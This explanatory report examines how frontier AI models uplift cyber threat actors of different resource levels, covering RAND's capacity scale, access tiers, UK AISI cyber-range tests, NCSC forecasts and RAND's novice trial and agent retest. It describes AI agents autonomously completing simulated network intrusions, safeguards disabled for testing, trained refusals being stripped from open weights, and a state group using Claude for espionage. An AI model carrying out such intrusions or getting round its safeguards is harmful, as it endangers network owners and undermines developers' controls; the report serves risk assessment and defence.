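# How access to frontier AI models changes what different threat actors can do

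## Kinds of attacker, kinds of access, and what uplift means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The leading models of 2026 write software, search it for weaknesses and carry out long tasks with little supervision, which helps both defenders and attackers of computer networks. Researchers call anyone who carries out or attempts deliberate harm a threat actor, and those who study misuse ask which threat actors gain when a frontier model becomes available, and by how much. A hobbyist and an intelligence agency start with very different capabilities, so the same model adds different things to each. They also differ in whether they have access to the model at all. Most published evidence on threat actors and AI concerns cyberattacks, and a smaller amount concerns biology.

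### Attackers by resources

A common scale for cyberattackers comes from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defined five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the staff, time and money behind an operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions.

| Level and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical actors |
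|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets |
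| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
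| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure that took decades to develop | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The levels describe operations, and one organisation can work at several of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but only a handful at OC5. The budgets also leave out what an attacker spent earlier. RAND points out that a state that already owns tools and infrastructure pays far less for its next attack than they cost to develop. The dollar figures therefore understate the gap between the bottom and top of the table.

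RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum and acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification. OC3, for example, includes both a lone employee with a grievance and a ten-person crime syndicate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep them together because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. RAND designed the scale to work out how well an AI developer must guard its models against theft, and it does not estimate how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. It also measures skill in security, which is a poor guide to who could work with a pathogen. It does give a baseline for measuring gains from AI, which for an OC1 operation is one person with a few days and $1,000.

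### Who can monitor, price and revoke

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) places model release terms on a spectrum from systems that a company keeps to itself to files that anyone can download.

Under internal use, only the developer's staff work with the model. The company can watch every request, pays for the computing and can stop at any time. An outsider would have to steal the model or have an accomplice inside the company. A thief would need the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to run it without restriction. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

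In a restricted release, the developer gives selected organisations access to the model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos this way because of the model's cyber abilities. The developer still sets the price, can log what its partners do and can end any partner's access. But more people now hold working credentials, and the developer has to rely partly on its partners' security.

With verified access, users apply to the developer, which checks who they are and what work they do, then gives them more capability or fewer safeguards than the public gets. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse some requests, automatic filters, monitoring and account bans. Here too, the developer can see the use, charge for it and end it. The weak point is the check, because an impostor who passes it gets the same access as a legitimate user.

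The next stage is a public service, free or paid, open to anyone with an account. The developer sets the price, or shares that decision with a licensed cloud host. Zhang notes that the developer can still update filters, watch patterns of use, revoke access or shut the system down. But these controls often work only after misuse has happened. A user banned for misuse had access to the model until someone noticed, and may come back under another name.

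All of these are closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service or a licensed host. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The user pays for computing, and nobody can recall the copies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer who releases weights gives up monitoring, filters and bans, because these all require control over access. People who have the weights can also often easily reverse the model's trained refusals, according to AISI. A company that rents out an open-weight model can still monitor its own customers, but a customer who objects to this can run the model elsewhere. AISI also lists benefits of open weights, including private hosting that sends no data to the developer,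 safety research that needs the weights, and a model to build on that no provider can change or withdraw.

An open-weight model may, after some months, match what only a closed model could do before. The form of access to that level of ability then changes, even if the closed model's developer changes nothing. The delay between the two models is called the capability lag, and AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare.

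Restrictions affect some attackers in RAND's table more than others. Price alone excludes almost nobody. A long automated attack run in AISI's tests cost about $85 at the advertised rate for Claude Opus 4.6, so an OC1 budget would cover eleven such runs. Selection and verification hinder an amateur more than a state. Of the 38 methods of stealing weights that RAND examined, its experts judged eight likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. A model withheld from the public could therefore be out of a hobbyist's reach but still be a realistic target for an intelligence service.

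### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better an actor does with a model than without it. The obvious form is a higher chance of success. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which sets out what the large AI developers in that industry body agree on, also counts reductions in the expertise, resources or time an attack takes. Many of those developers set their safety thresholds at "significant" or "material" uplift, but they have not agreed on how much uplift that is.

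In an invented example, 100 amateurs try to break into a practice network with a search engine and the usual free tools, and 10 succeed. Another 100, randomly assigned from the same pool, also have a new model, and 30 succeed. The uplift is 20 percentage points, or a threefold rise. Reporting both figures helps because a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 is also threefold but is only 0.2 percentage points. Researchers need two groups because people who have already tried the task may do better the second time even without the model.

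Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge already allow, so its size depends heavily on what counts as existing. Suppose that 10 amateurs in 100 succeed with a search engine, 25 with an older model that is free to download, and 30 with the new model. The new model adds 20 points compared with the search engine, but only 5 compared with the older model. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses "traditional attack methods" as its baseline, which points to the larger number. Zhang's baseline is whatever is already available, including earlier models. The smaller number seems right for deciding whether to release the new model, since withholding it would remove only those 5 points. But under that baseline, a series of releases can each add a little risk to the one before and together add a great deal,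 without any single release looking dangerous.

The number of people who try matters too. Let n be the number of attempts in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. Marginal risk is then n₁p₁h₁ − n₀p₀h₀, where the subscript 1 means the world with the new model and 0 the world without it. If 200 amateurs try each year and the harm per success stays constant, raising the chance of success from 25% to 30% increases the number of successes from 50 to 60. If the model also makes the attempt so easy that another 200 people try, the number of successes rises to 120, and most of the increase comes from people who would otherwise never have tried. A trial with a hundred participants in each group can estimate p but not n, because the researchers chose how many people took part.

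An average success rate also combines different kinds of gain. One is that newcomers become able to act at all. For example, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a publicly available AI system given prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge solved exercises that most people with help from a 2025 chatbot had failed.

Professionals may instead do the same work faster or more cheaply. If a criminal group would have broken in anyway, a trial that measures only success would show zero uplift. The group still saves hours and wages, and may later be able to attack more victims each month.

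The third effect is that experts do things they could not do before. In cybersecurity this would mostly mean finding and using flaws that no one else had found. A flaw in software is a vulnerability, code that takes advantage of it is an exploit, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The Frontier Model Forum reports that nearly every member company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major warning threshold. Yet the same companies' policies focus on people with little skill and generally set no threshold for well-resourced expert groups. The Forum thinks these groups may gain less at first but could do the most harm. The experimental evidence is probably also mostly about people with little skill, because state hackers don't volunteer for trials as students do.

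### How testers measure a model

Much of the evidence on cyberattacks involves no human attacker. Testers give the model a target and see how far it gets.

They limit its effort by capping the tokens it can use. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and each is about three quarters of an English word on average. Developers charge by the token, so a cap on tokens also caps the cost. AISI often allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt at a short cyber task, and it allows up to 100 million, or about 75 million words, for a long one.

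An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take many actions in sequence. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, whereas a chatbot answers and waits for the next question. The software, called scaffolding, supplies the tools, the memory and the means of chaining steps. An agent's test score depends on both its scaffolding and the number of tokens it may use. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI acknowledges that its simple scaffold and 2.5-million-token limit understate what models can do. It keeps the limit to compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer estimate how long a task they can handle.

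The shorter tests are mostly capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained security exercises in which finding a hidden piece of text, the flag, proves success. AISI grades its short tasks by the experience a person would need. The set it uses for historical comparison has 70 tasks: 18 for people with a technical background and little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten, and only 8 for experts with more than ten.

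Even a hard challenge tests a skill in isolation. An intrusion into a real company can take dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake may surface much later. A cyber range is a simulated network used to test whether a person or a model can complete a multi-step attack like this.

### "The Last Ones"

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes "The Last Ones", an AISI cyber range that imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. Testers score partial progress. In the runs the study analysed, each model had five independent attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, and software condensed the earlier part of the record so that the model could keep going.

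AISI notes that when a run stalls, the count of completed steps doesn't show whether the model lacked the security skill for a particular step or failed to keep track of a long task.

The estimate of how long a human expert would need rose from about 14 hours in March 2026 to 20 in April, in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The July comparison of open-weight models also gives roughly 20. Neither publication explains the increase, and a longer attack route cannot be the reason, since the range had 32 steps throughout. The most likely explanation is that these numbers are rough. Even for its short tasks, AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest, and it warns that other experts could be faster or slower than the ones it timed. Human hours are also an imperfect guide to difficulty for a model, because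 some tasks that are quick for people are hard for models, and vice versa. Twenty hours is best read as a few working days for a specialist.

The simulation is also easier than a well-run company network. It has no active defenders to notice the intruder and lock it out, and it lacks defensive tools that real networks often have. The model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so it can try one noisy approach after another and use up only tokens, whereas a human intruder would have to weigh each attempt against the risk of discovery. The exercise starts after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network, so it doesn't test the work of getting in. AISI also built the weaknesses into the network on purpose, so a route to the end certainly exists.

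In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test also probably understates the model's capability, because scores were still rising at the 100-million-token limit. Because the model works alone, the range measures capability, not uplift. Estimating how much the model would help an OC1 amateur or an OC3 syndicate requires further assumptions about what each could have done without it.

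Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect an attack and respond, although such tests cost much more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI has since built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity authority. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so members of the public using either model through OpenAI's service should not expect the same performance.

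## What government threat assessments said about each group, 2024 to 2026

Tests such as "The Last Ones" measure what a model can do alone, while government threat assessments forecast what each group of attackers will do with AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published assessments in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026, and an article on frontier AI in March 2026. Some of the early forecasts can now be checked against what has happened since.

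### The January 2024 table

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covered the next two years. It sorted attackers into three groups by skill and resources, and rated how much AI would help each with five parts of an intrusion.

| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
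|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Tools (malware and exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement (from machine to machine inside a network) | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
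| Exfiltration (taking data out) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The scale runs from minimal to moderate to "uplift" to significant, so "uplift" is a higher rating than "moderate uplift". One cell, on the tools of the most capable states, gives a probability rather than a size. The ratings compare each group with its own earlier performance, so hacktivists, who break into or disrupt systems for a political cause, could gain more than an intelligence agency and still be far behind it.

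The columns correspond loosely to RAND's scale, with OC4 and OC5 on the left, OC3 in the middle and OC1 and OC2 on the right.

The biggest gains were in social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. Chatbots could already write convincing messages without the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal phishing. All three groups also gained in exfiltration, because a model can summarise stolen files and pick out the valuable ones.

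The NCSC expected much less from AI in writing malware, finding vulnerabilities and moving through a network, where it thought attackers would still rely on human experts. This was mainly because it assumed that an attacker who wanted advanced help would need to train a model on good examples of malicious code. It saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough malware to do so. It discussed publicly available models mostly as an aid to simple work such as phishing. The assessment does not discuss safeguards or the difference between closed and open-weight models.

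The NCSC's treatment of novices is inconsistent. Its table lists a moderate gain for them in malware and exploits, but beneath the table the NCSC forecast that any limited gain would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable. Perhaps the table includes gains from tools that novices buy, since the NCSC thought it almost certain that skilled groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay.

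The NCSC assumed throughout its forecast that there would be no significant breakthrough towards transformative AI, meaning AI with society-wide effects. It warned that such a breakthrough could change its view of malware and zero-days.

### What "unlikely" means

The NCSC uses the probability yardstick of the UK's intelligence assessment profession, which ties each term to a range.

| Term | Probability |
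|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Readers could easily misread two of these terms. A "realistic possibility" is nearly an even chance, and something "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten. If a development the NCSC called unlikely happens, that is weak evidence against its judgement.

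The yardstick helps only if the predicted event is clearly defined, and many of the events are not. Five of the six key judgements in the May 2025 assessment contain the phrase "almost certainly", but they concern things like an increase in the frequency and intensity of threats, without giving a starting figure or a minimum increase, which makes them very hard to get wrong. The 2024 assessment does offer a rough test, stating that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would show that attackers had managed to harness AI. But attacks can increase for other reasons, such as a war or a new criminal business, so the test cannot isolate AI's contribution.

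Readers also can't check the evidence. The NCSC says it combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, but it doesn't say which source supports which judgement, cite incidents or give confidence ratings. When it wrote in 2024 that every type of attacker was already using AI, it may have been relying on intercepted messages or only on vendors' reports. Pat McFadden, then a senior UK minister, told the agency's 2025 conference that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", as Tech Monitor reported. The government released the conclusions but not the intelligence behind them.

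Secret evidence is useful because an intelligence agency may see state operations that no company or academic knows about, and the public record is probably thinnest for those attackers. But outsiders cannot see that evidence, so they cannot tell a well-supported rating from an educated guess.

### The May 2025 assessment

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, left out the table. The NCSC had focused mainly on phishing in 2024, but it now thought the most significant development would highly likely be AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development.

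The NCSC assessed known and unknown flaws separately. Once a flaw is disclosed, attackers try to exploit it before organisations install the fix. The time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shrink it further. This would help any attacker who could find unpatched systems. The NCSC expected AI to make a smaller group better at finding and using unknown flaws (zero-days), namely skilled attackers who could fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) or build their own.

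The forecasts therefore differed by group. Only highly capable states with money, good training data and expertise would be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations. Most other groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. Skilled criminals would look for ways around the safeguards on those models and sell the result as a service. Novices, starting with little ability, would get better at opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

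In its most specific forecast, the NCSC judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed by 2027. On the probability yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between a quarter and a third. The NCSC expected that skilled people would still be needed, though they would automate parts of the work. It also wrote that technical surprise was likely, a more cautious starting point than the 2024 assumption that there would be no breakthrough.

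The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, so it expected a divide between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled attackers and a large share that did not.

### £65 an attempt

In March 2026 the NCSC published an article that included test results for AI models, which its assessments had lacked. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* confirms that the two bodies wrote it together and that it was mainly about how defenders could use AI, though the test results received more attention. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), a press release on a white paper by two cybersecurity and AI specialists, says that over eighteen months the best public models went from almost no progress on a test called "The Last Ones" to completing more than half of its steps, for around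 £65 an attempt.

"More than half" slightly overstates the average. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an online summary of the NCSC article, gives an average of 15.6 of 32 steps (49%) for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of seven models. The model's best single run reached 22 steps (69%).

Part of the improvement also came from spending more on each attempt. The summary gives an average of 9.8 steps for the same model without extended running time, compared with fewer than two for the best model eighteen months earlier. The extra running time raised the average to 15.6 and required no additional skill from the operator. The NCSC's 2024 assessment had listed expertise, equipment, time and money as what an attacker needed for advanced uses of AI, and in this test a small amount of money replaced some of the expertise.

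Each attempt cost £65, but none had yet completed the simulated attack. Cheap retries don't help if the model always gets stuck at a step it cannot do. A real attacker would also have to pay for the initial access to the network that the range provides for free, and the model's provider might ban the account partway through. The models also set off many security alerts, and they did much worse on a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system.

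UK officials have themselves warned that this kind of evidence, from tests in synthetic environments, gives only a limited understanding of real-world use. The warning appears in *When AI leaves the lab*, the UK Government's account of using frontier models to look for flaws in its own public code.

In April, about a month after the finding that no model could finish the range, Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI later wrote that a newer version had completed both of AISI's simulations.

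### The Five Eyes statement of 22 June 2026

The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Six officials from their cyber agencies signed the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published. They expected frontier models to exceed industry forecasts at the time and to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

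The officials did not specify how many months, or what would count as a transformation. They gave no probabilities, although the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was a signatory and his agency uses the yardstick. They named no country or criminal group. They came closest to distinguishing between attackers when they wrote that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors, which suggests gains for people with little skill. They also wrote that AI increases the speed and complexity of attacks, which could apply to any attacker, and that adversaries were already using it.

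The signatories were writing for company boards, and most of the text is advice to install fixes faster, disconnect systems that need not be online, replace unsupported software, control who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of these actions was new. The warning is clear enough, but it can't be scored as a forecast because almost any large change in AI and security by mid-2027, or even a fairly small one, would fit it.

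The agencies' claim that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in months is easier to check. The NCSC's own March article was already an example, because a model finished the attack the following month.

### Reviews that show their sources

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, works from recorded incidents. Its Threat Landscape for 2025 covered 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025 and relied mainly on open sources. ENISA noted that by early 2025, AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide. This figure is easier to scrutinize than the NCSC's "significant uplift", because readers can ask how messages were identified as AI-written. But incident records miss undetected intrusions and arrive late, so these contain nothing about models released in 2026. Even if the 80% figure is correct, it shows how widely attackers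 use AI, not how much it helps them.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a review of published research by more than 100 experts. The report found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI, and that an AI agent in one competition had identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It assessed that fully autonomous attacks remained limited and that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The report cites the evidence for these judgments, so readers can tell which later results should change them. One such result, the completed attack simulation, came two months later.

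The three methods therefore have different weaknesses. The NCSC may know more about states than it can publish, ENISA counts what has already happened, and an expert review depends on research that is often months old when the review is published. All three lagged behind what the models could do in automation. The NCSC came closest to allowing for this by warning of technical surprise.

### The autumn 2026 assessments

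In November 2026, the NCSC published its annual review and its newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028. In the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations.

The agency's main forecast for 2028 is that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI. If "likely" is used as defined in the probability yardstick, the chance is 55–75%. The 75% in RUSI's title is the share of attacks on UK infrastructure that come from hostile states, and doesn't measure how much AI helps them. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face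 AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the warning included attacks on critical infrastructure and covered both criminals and states, including China and Russia. The headline of the agency's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, omitted "likely" and described the UK as "facing" such attacks within two years.

Horne also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. He said the danger came from AI finding and exploiting long-tolerated weaknesses at scale, and that AI had not invented new ways to attack. As evidence, he cited large technology companies repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patching more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet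 seen a matching rise in exploitation.

In December the NCSC followed this with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which Peter Haigh argued that the progress of frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

### How the forecasts did

The NCSC's May 2025 forecast about vulnerability research has held up best. It said that AI's most significant effect would come from finding and exploiting flaws, and eighteen months later the agency's chief pointed to a large number of newly found ones. The only effect visible so far is that defenders are finding more flaws. Attackers may be slower to adopt the same methods, or they may be using zero-days that nobody has noticed. They may also never have lacked flaws to exploit, since many organisations leave old ones unpatched. In that case, more discovery would change less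 than the number of fixes suggests.

Models have most clearly overtaken the forecast on full automation, at least in the laboratory. Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" eleven months after the NCSC called end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely to 2027, though that network was small and undefended and may not have required an advanced attack. Much stronger evidence came in December 2026, nineteen months after the forecast, when AISI reported that OpenAI's models had solved the harder Zero Energy range. The Surrey specialists argued as recently as August that AI did not yet find new ways into networks with basic security in place, and their view now needs the same revision.

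Whether real attackers have reached that point is a separate question. A Chinese state-backed group left most of the work to Claude in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but people still approved the main steps. This case fits the NCSC's claim that skilled people would have to stay involved. The NCSC had allowed up to a 35% chance that it was wrong, so its forecast was reasonable, though it soon became out of date.

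In its assessment of states, the NCSC wrongly expected the most advanced uses of AI to depend on private data and specially built models, which only a few governments could afford. The strongest capabilities instead appeared in general-purpose models from commercial developers. A developer's decision about whom to serve therefore matters much more than a state's malware collection. States may still gain the most, because they have more experts to direct a model and a better chance of stealing one, but no public evidence settles this.

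The predictions about organised crime are harder to fault but less informative. In 2024 the NCSC thought AI would likely contribute to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. One gang writing better phishing messages with AI would be enough to make that true. The table's prediction of "minimal uplift" for criminals' tools was more specific, and it looks too low for 2026. But it covered only two years, which ended two months before the March 2026 results came out, so it may have been right for most of that time.

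The NCSC correctly predicted that AI would help novices, but it underestimated how far that help would extend. It rated their gain in lateral movement at zero, yet by early 2026 a model could carry out part of an attack across a simulated network for £65 without human guidance. The NCSC also expected novices to get much of their help from skilled criminals who bypassed a model's safeguards and sold the result. Sperisen and colleagues instead used novice-style prompts on a publicly available system, without a criminal supplier.

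## The RAND trial of novices and its retest with AI agents

The NCSC expected AI to help people with little skill but published no measurements of how much. RAND ran a randomised trial for AISI in which 157 people attempted hacking exercises, and found little clear benefit from AI. RAND later gave the same exercises to AI agents, which solved all of them.

### Four people and ChatGPT

The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, had tried something similar on a tiny scale in June 2023 (Hamin and Scott, 2024, *Hacking with AI*). Four people spent a week on online games that teach basic hacking skills. Three had no coding experience, and the fourth had three years. On each level they used either ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, or Google Search and other websites.

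Players found ChatGPT much faster than a web search when they needed a specific command, such as one to find a file. It was less useful on open-ended tasks, partly because beginners couldn't tell when it was wrong. In one puzzle it returned a string with 25 of 30 characters in the right place, including those at the start and end, so the error was easy to miss. One player spent over an hour on the wrong path because of an incorrect value and called ChatGPT's approachability a "false comfort". ChatGPT tended to refuse broad questions about breaking into systems, though it answered many narrower ones.

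Hamin and Scott concluded that ChatGPT was not ready to be a novice's co-pilot. They thought it might help slightly with exploring a network, where the NCSC had predicted no gain. Four players are too few for a numerical estimate, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. But the players had trouble spotting errors and knowing what to ask, and an agent can partly handle both for itself.

### 157 people, three attack chains

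*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers gave half of the participants AI tools and assigned the other half to control groups without AI. They sorted participants into skill tiers, from novices to technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

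The exercises covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that followed an attack from start to finish. Participants had eight hours. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so they had to decide what to ask and then apply the answers themselves.

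On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants did so 1.4 times faster. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

### What the trial could detect

The estimates were generally not statistically significant, meaning that differences this large could fairly easily have arisen by chance even if AI had no effect.

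An invented example shows how uncertain the results of a trial this size can be. Suppose 58% of 39 novices with AI completed the easiest chain, compared with 40% of 39 novices without it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 40. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points over a 40% completion rate, researchers would need nearly 120 people in each group. For a gain of 5 points, they would need about 1,500 in each.

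So the trial doesn't establish whether chatbots helped novices. A useful gain could easily have gone undetected. The trial found no gain big enough to get nearly every novice through the chains, and one that large would probably have shown up.

The comparison between skill groups is even less certain because it combines the errors in two estimates. Aguirre and colleagues note that the larger figure for novices may reflect the "skill-levelling" seen in other studies, in which AI helps weaker performers more than strong ones. That is plausible, but technical participants may also have had less room to improve on the easiest chain if more of them could already finish it.

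The harder chains are even less informative about uplift because nearly everyone failed them. A count of completions cannot distinguish a chatbot that gives no help from one that gets people halfway. The results do show that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable most of these novices to complete those attacks in a working day.

The speed figures are also statistically insignificant, and they cover only people who finished. AI may have helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up. Those novices would probably have been slow, so their times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

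The control groups had no AI, so the gain from a new model over an older one would probably be smaller than these figures.

### Getting started

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would help with every step.

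The distinction matters because an attacker has to get through every step. In an invented chain of six steps, a novice with an 80% chance of success at each would finish about 26% of the time. If AI made the first two steps certain and did nothing for the rest, the figure would rise to 41%, a gain not far from RAND's 18 points. If AI raised the chance of success at every step to 95%, the novice would finish 74% of the time. If the novice could not do one of the later steps at all, help with the early ones would not be enough. This could explain why people made some progress with AI but still couldn't finish the harder chains.

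Help getting started probably matters more outside a trial. RAND's participants had already agreed to spend hours on hacking exercises, whereas many people with a passing interest in hacking presumably give up at the first obstacle. If a chatbot gets them past it, the number of hacking attempts rises. RAND advises security teams to prepare for attackers who persist for longer, and AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers.

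### Refusals slowed people down

Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. RAND reports that this made participants less efficient. The safeguards therefore reduced the measured uplift, and the same models without them might have helped more.

Inexperienced users seem to meet more refusals. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 people, most of them undergraduates, during a 24-hour capture-the-flag competition at a university. They could use several Claude models through an assistant. Just over half had little or no experience of using AI for security challenges, but their chats accounted for 91% of the errors caused by safeguards. These users tended to ask bluntly for what they wanted.

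This protection hinders novices, the people a developer most wants to slow down, but it depends partly on the user's clumsy wording. Autonomous agents using the same Claude models on the same challenges did not run into the same trouble.

### The retest

RAND published the retest in June 2026, a month after publishing the trial. Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone could pay to use both models, whereas access to Claude Mythos Preview was restricted.

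| | Human trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the exercises | 157 people, half of them with AI | AI agents, with a researcher stepping in when a process hung |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models available by August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of help | A chatbot that answered questions | An agent that ran its own commands |
| Time | Eight hours allowed | Under an hour for each challenge |
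| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | Agents solved all of them |

Model use cost less than $20 for all the challenges together, a small fraction of an OC1 attacker's budget.

During the retest, one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. At least one result therefore did not come from a clean start, which slightly complicates the time and cost figures. The gap between the agents and the human participants is so large that this hardly affects the main conclusion. Sperisen and colleagues treat the reuse as a finding about security, because an agent might exploit a real system that someone had broken into earlier and that its owner had only partly repaired.

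### Newer models or a different tool?

RAND switched to newer models and from chatbots to agents at the same time, so the retest cannot show which change made the difference. The competition that Tang and colleagues studied helps separate the two effects, because the researchers ran autonomous agents on the same Claude models that the participants could use.

The best agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 in fees. People with access to the same model mostly did worse, so how the model was used seems to have mattered a great deal. The comparison with humans is not perfectly fair, because each agent was allowed up to three attempts at a challenge. The model mattered too, since the same agent scored only 1,100 points on the older and weaker Claude Haiku 3.5.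 The use of an agent and the stronger model probably both contributed to RAND's result.

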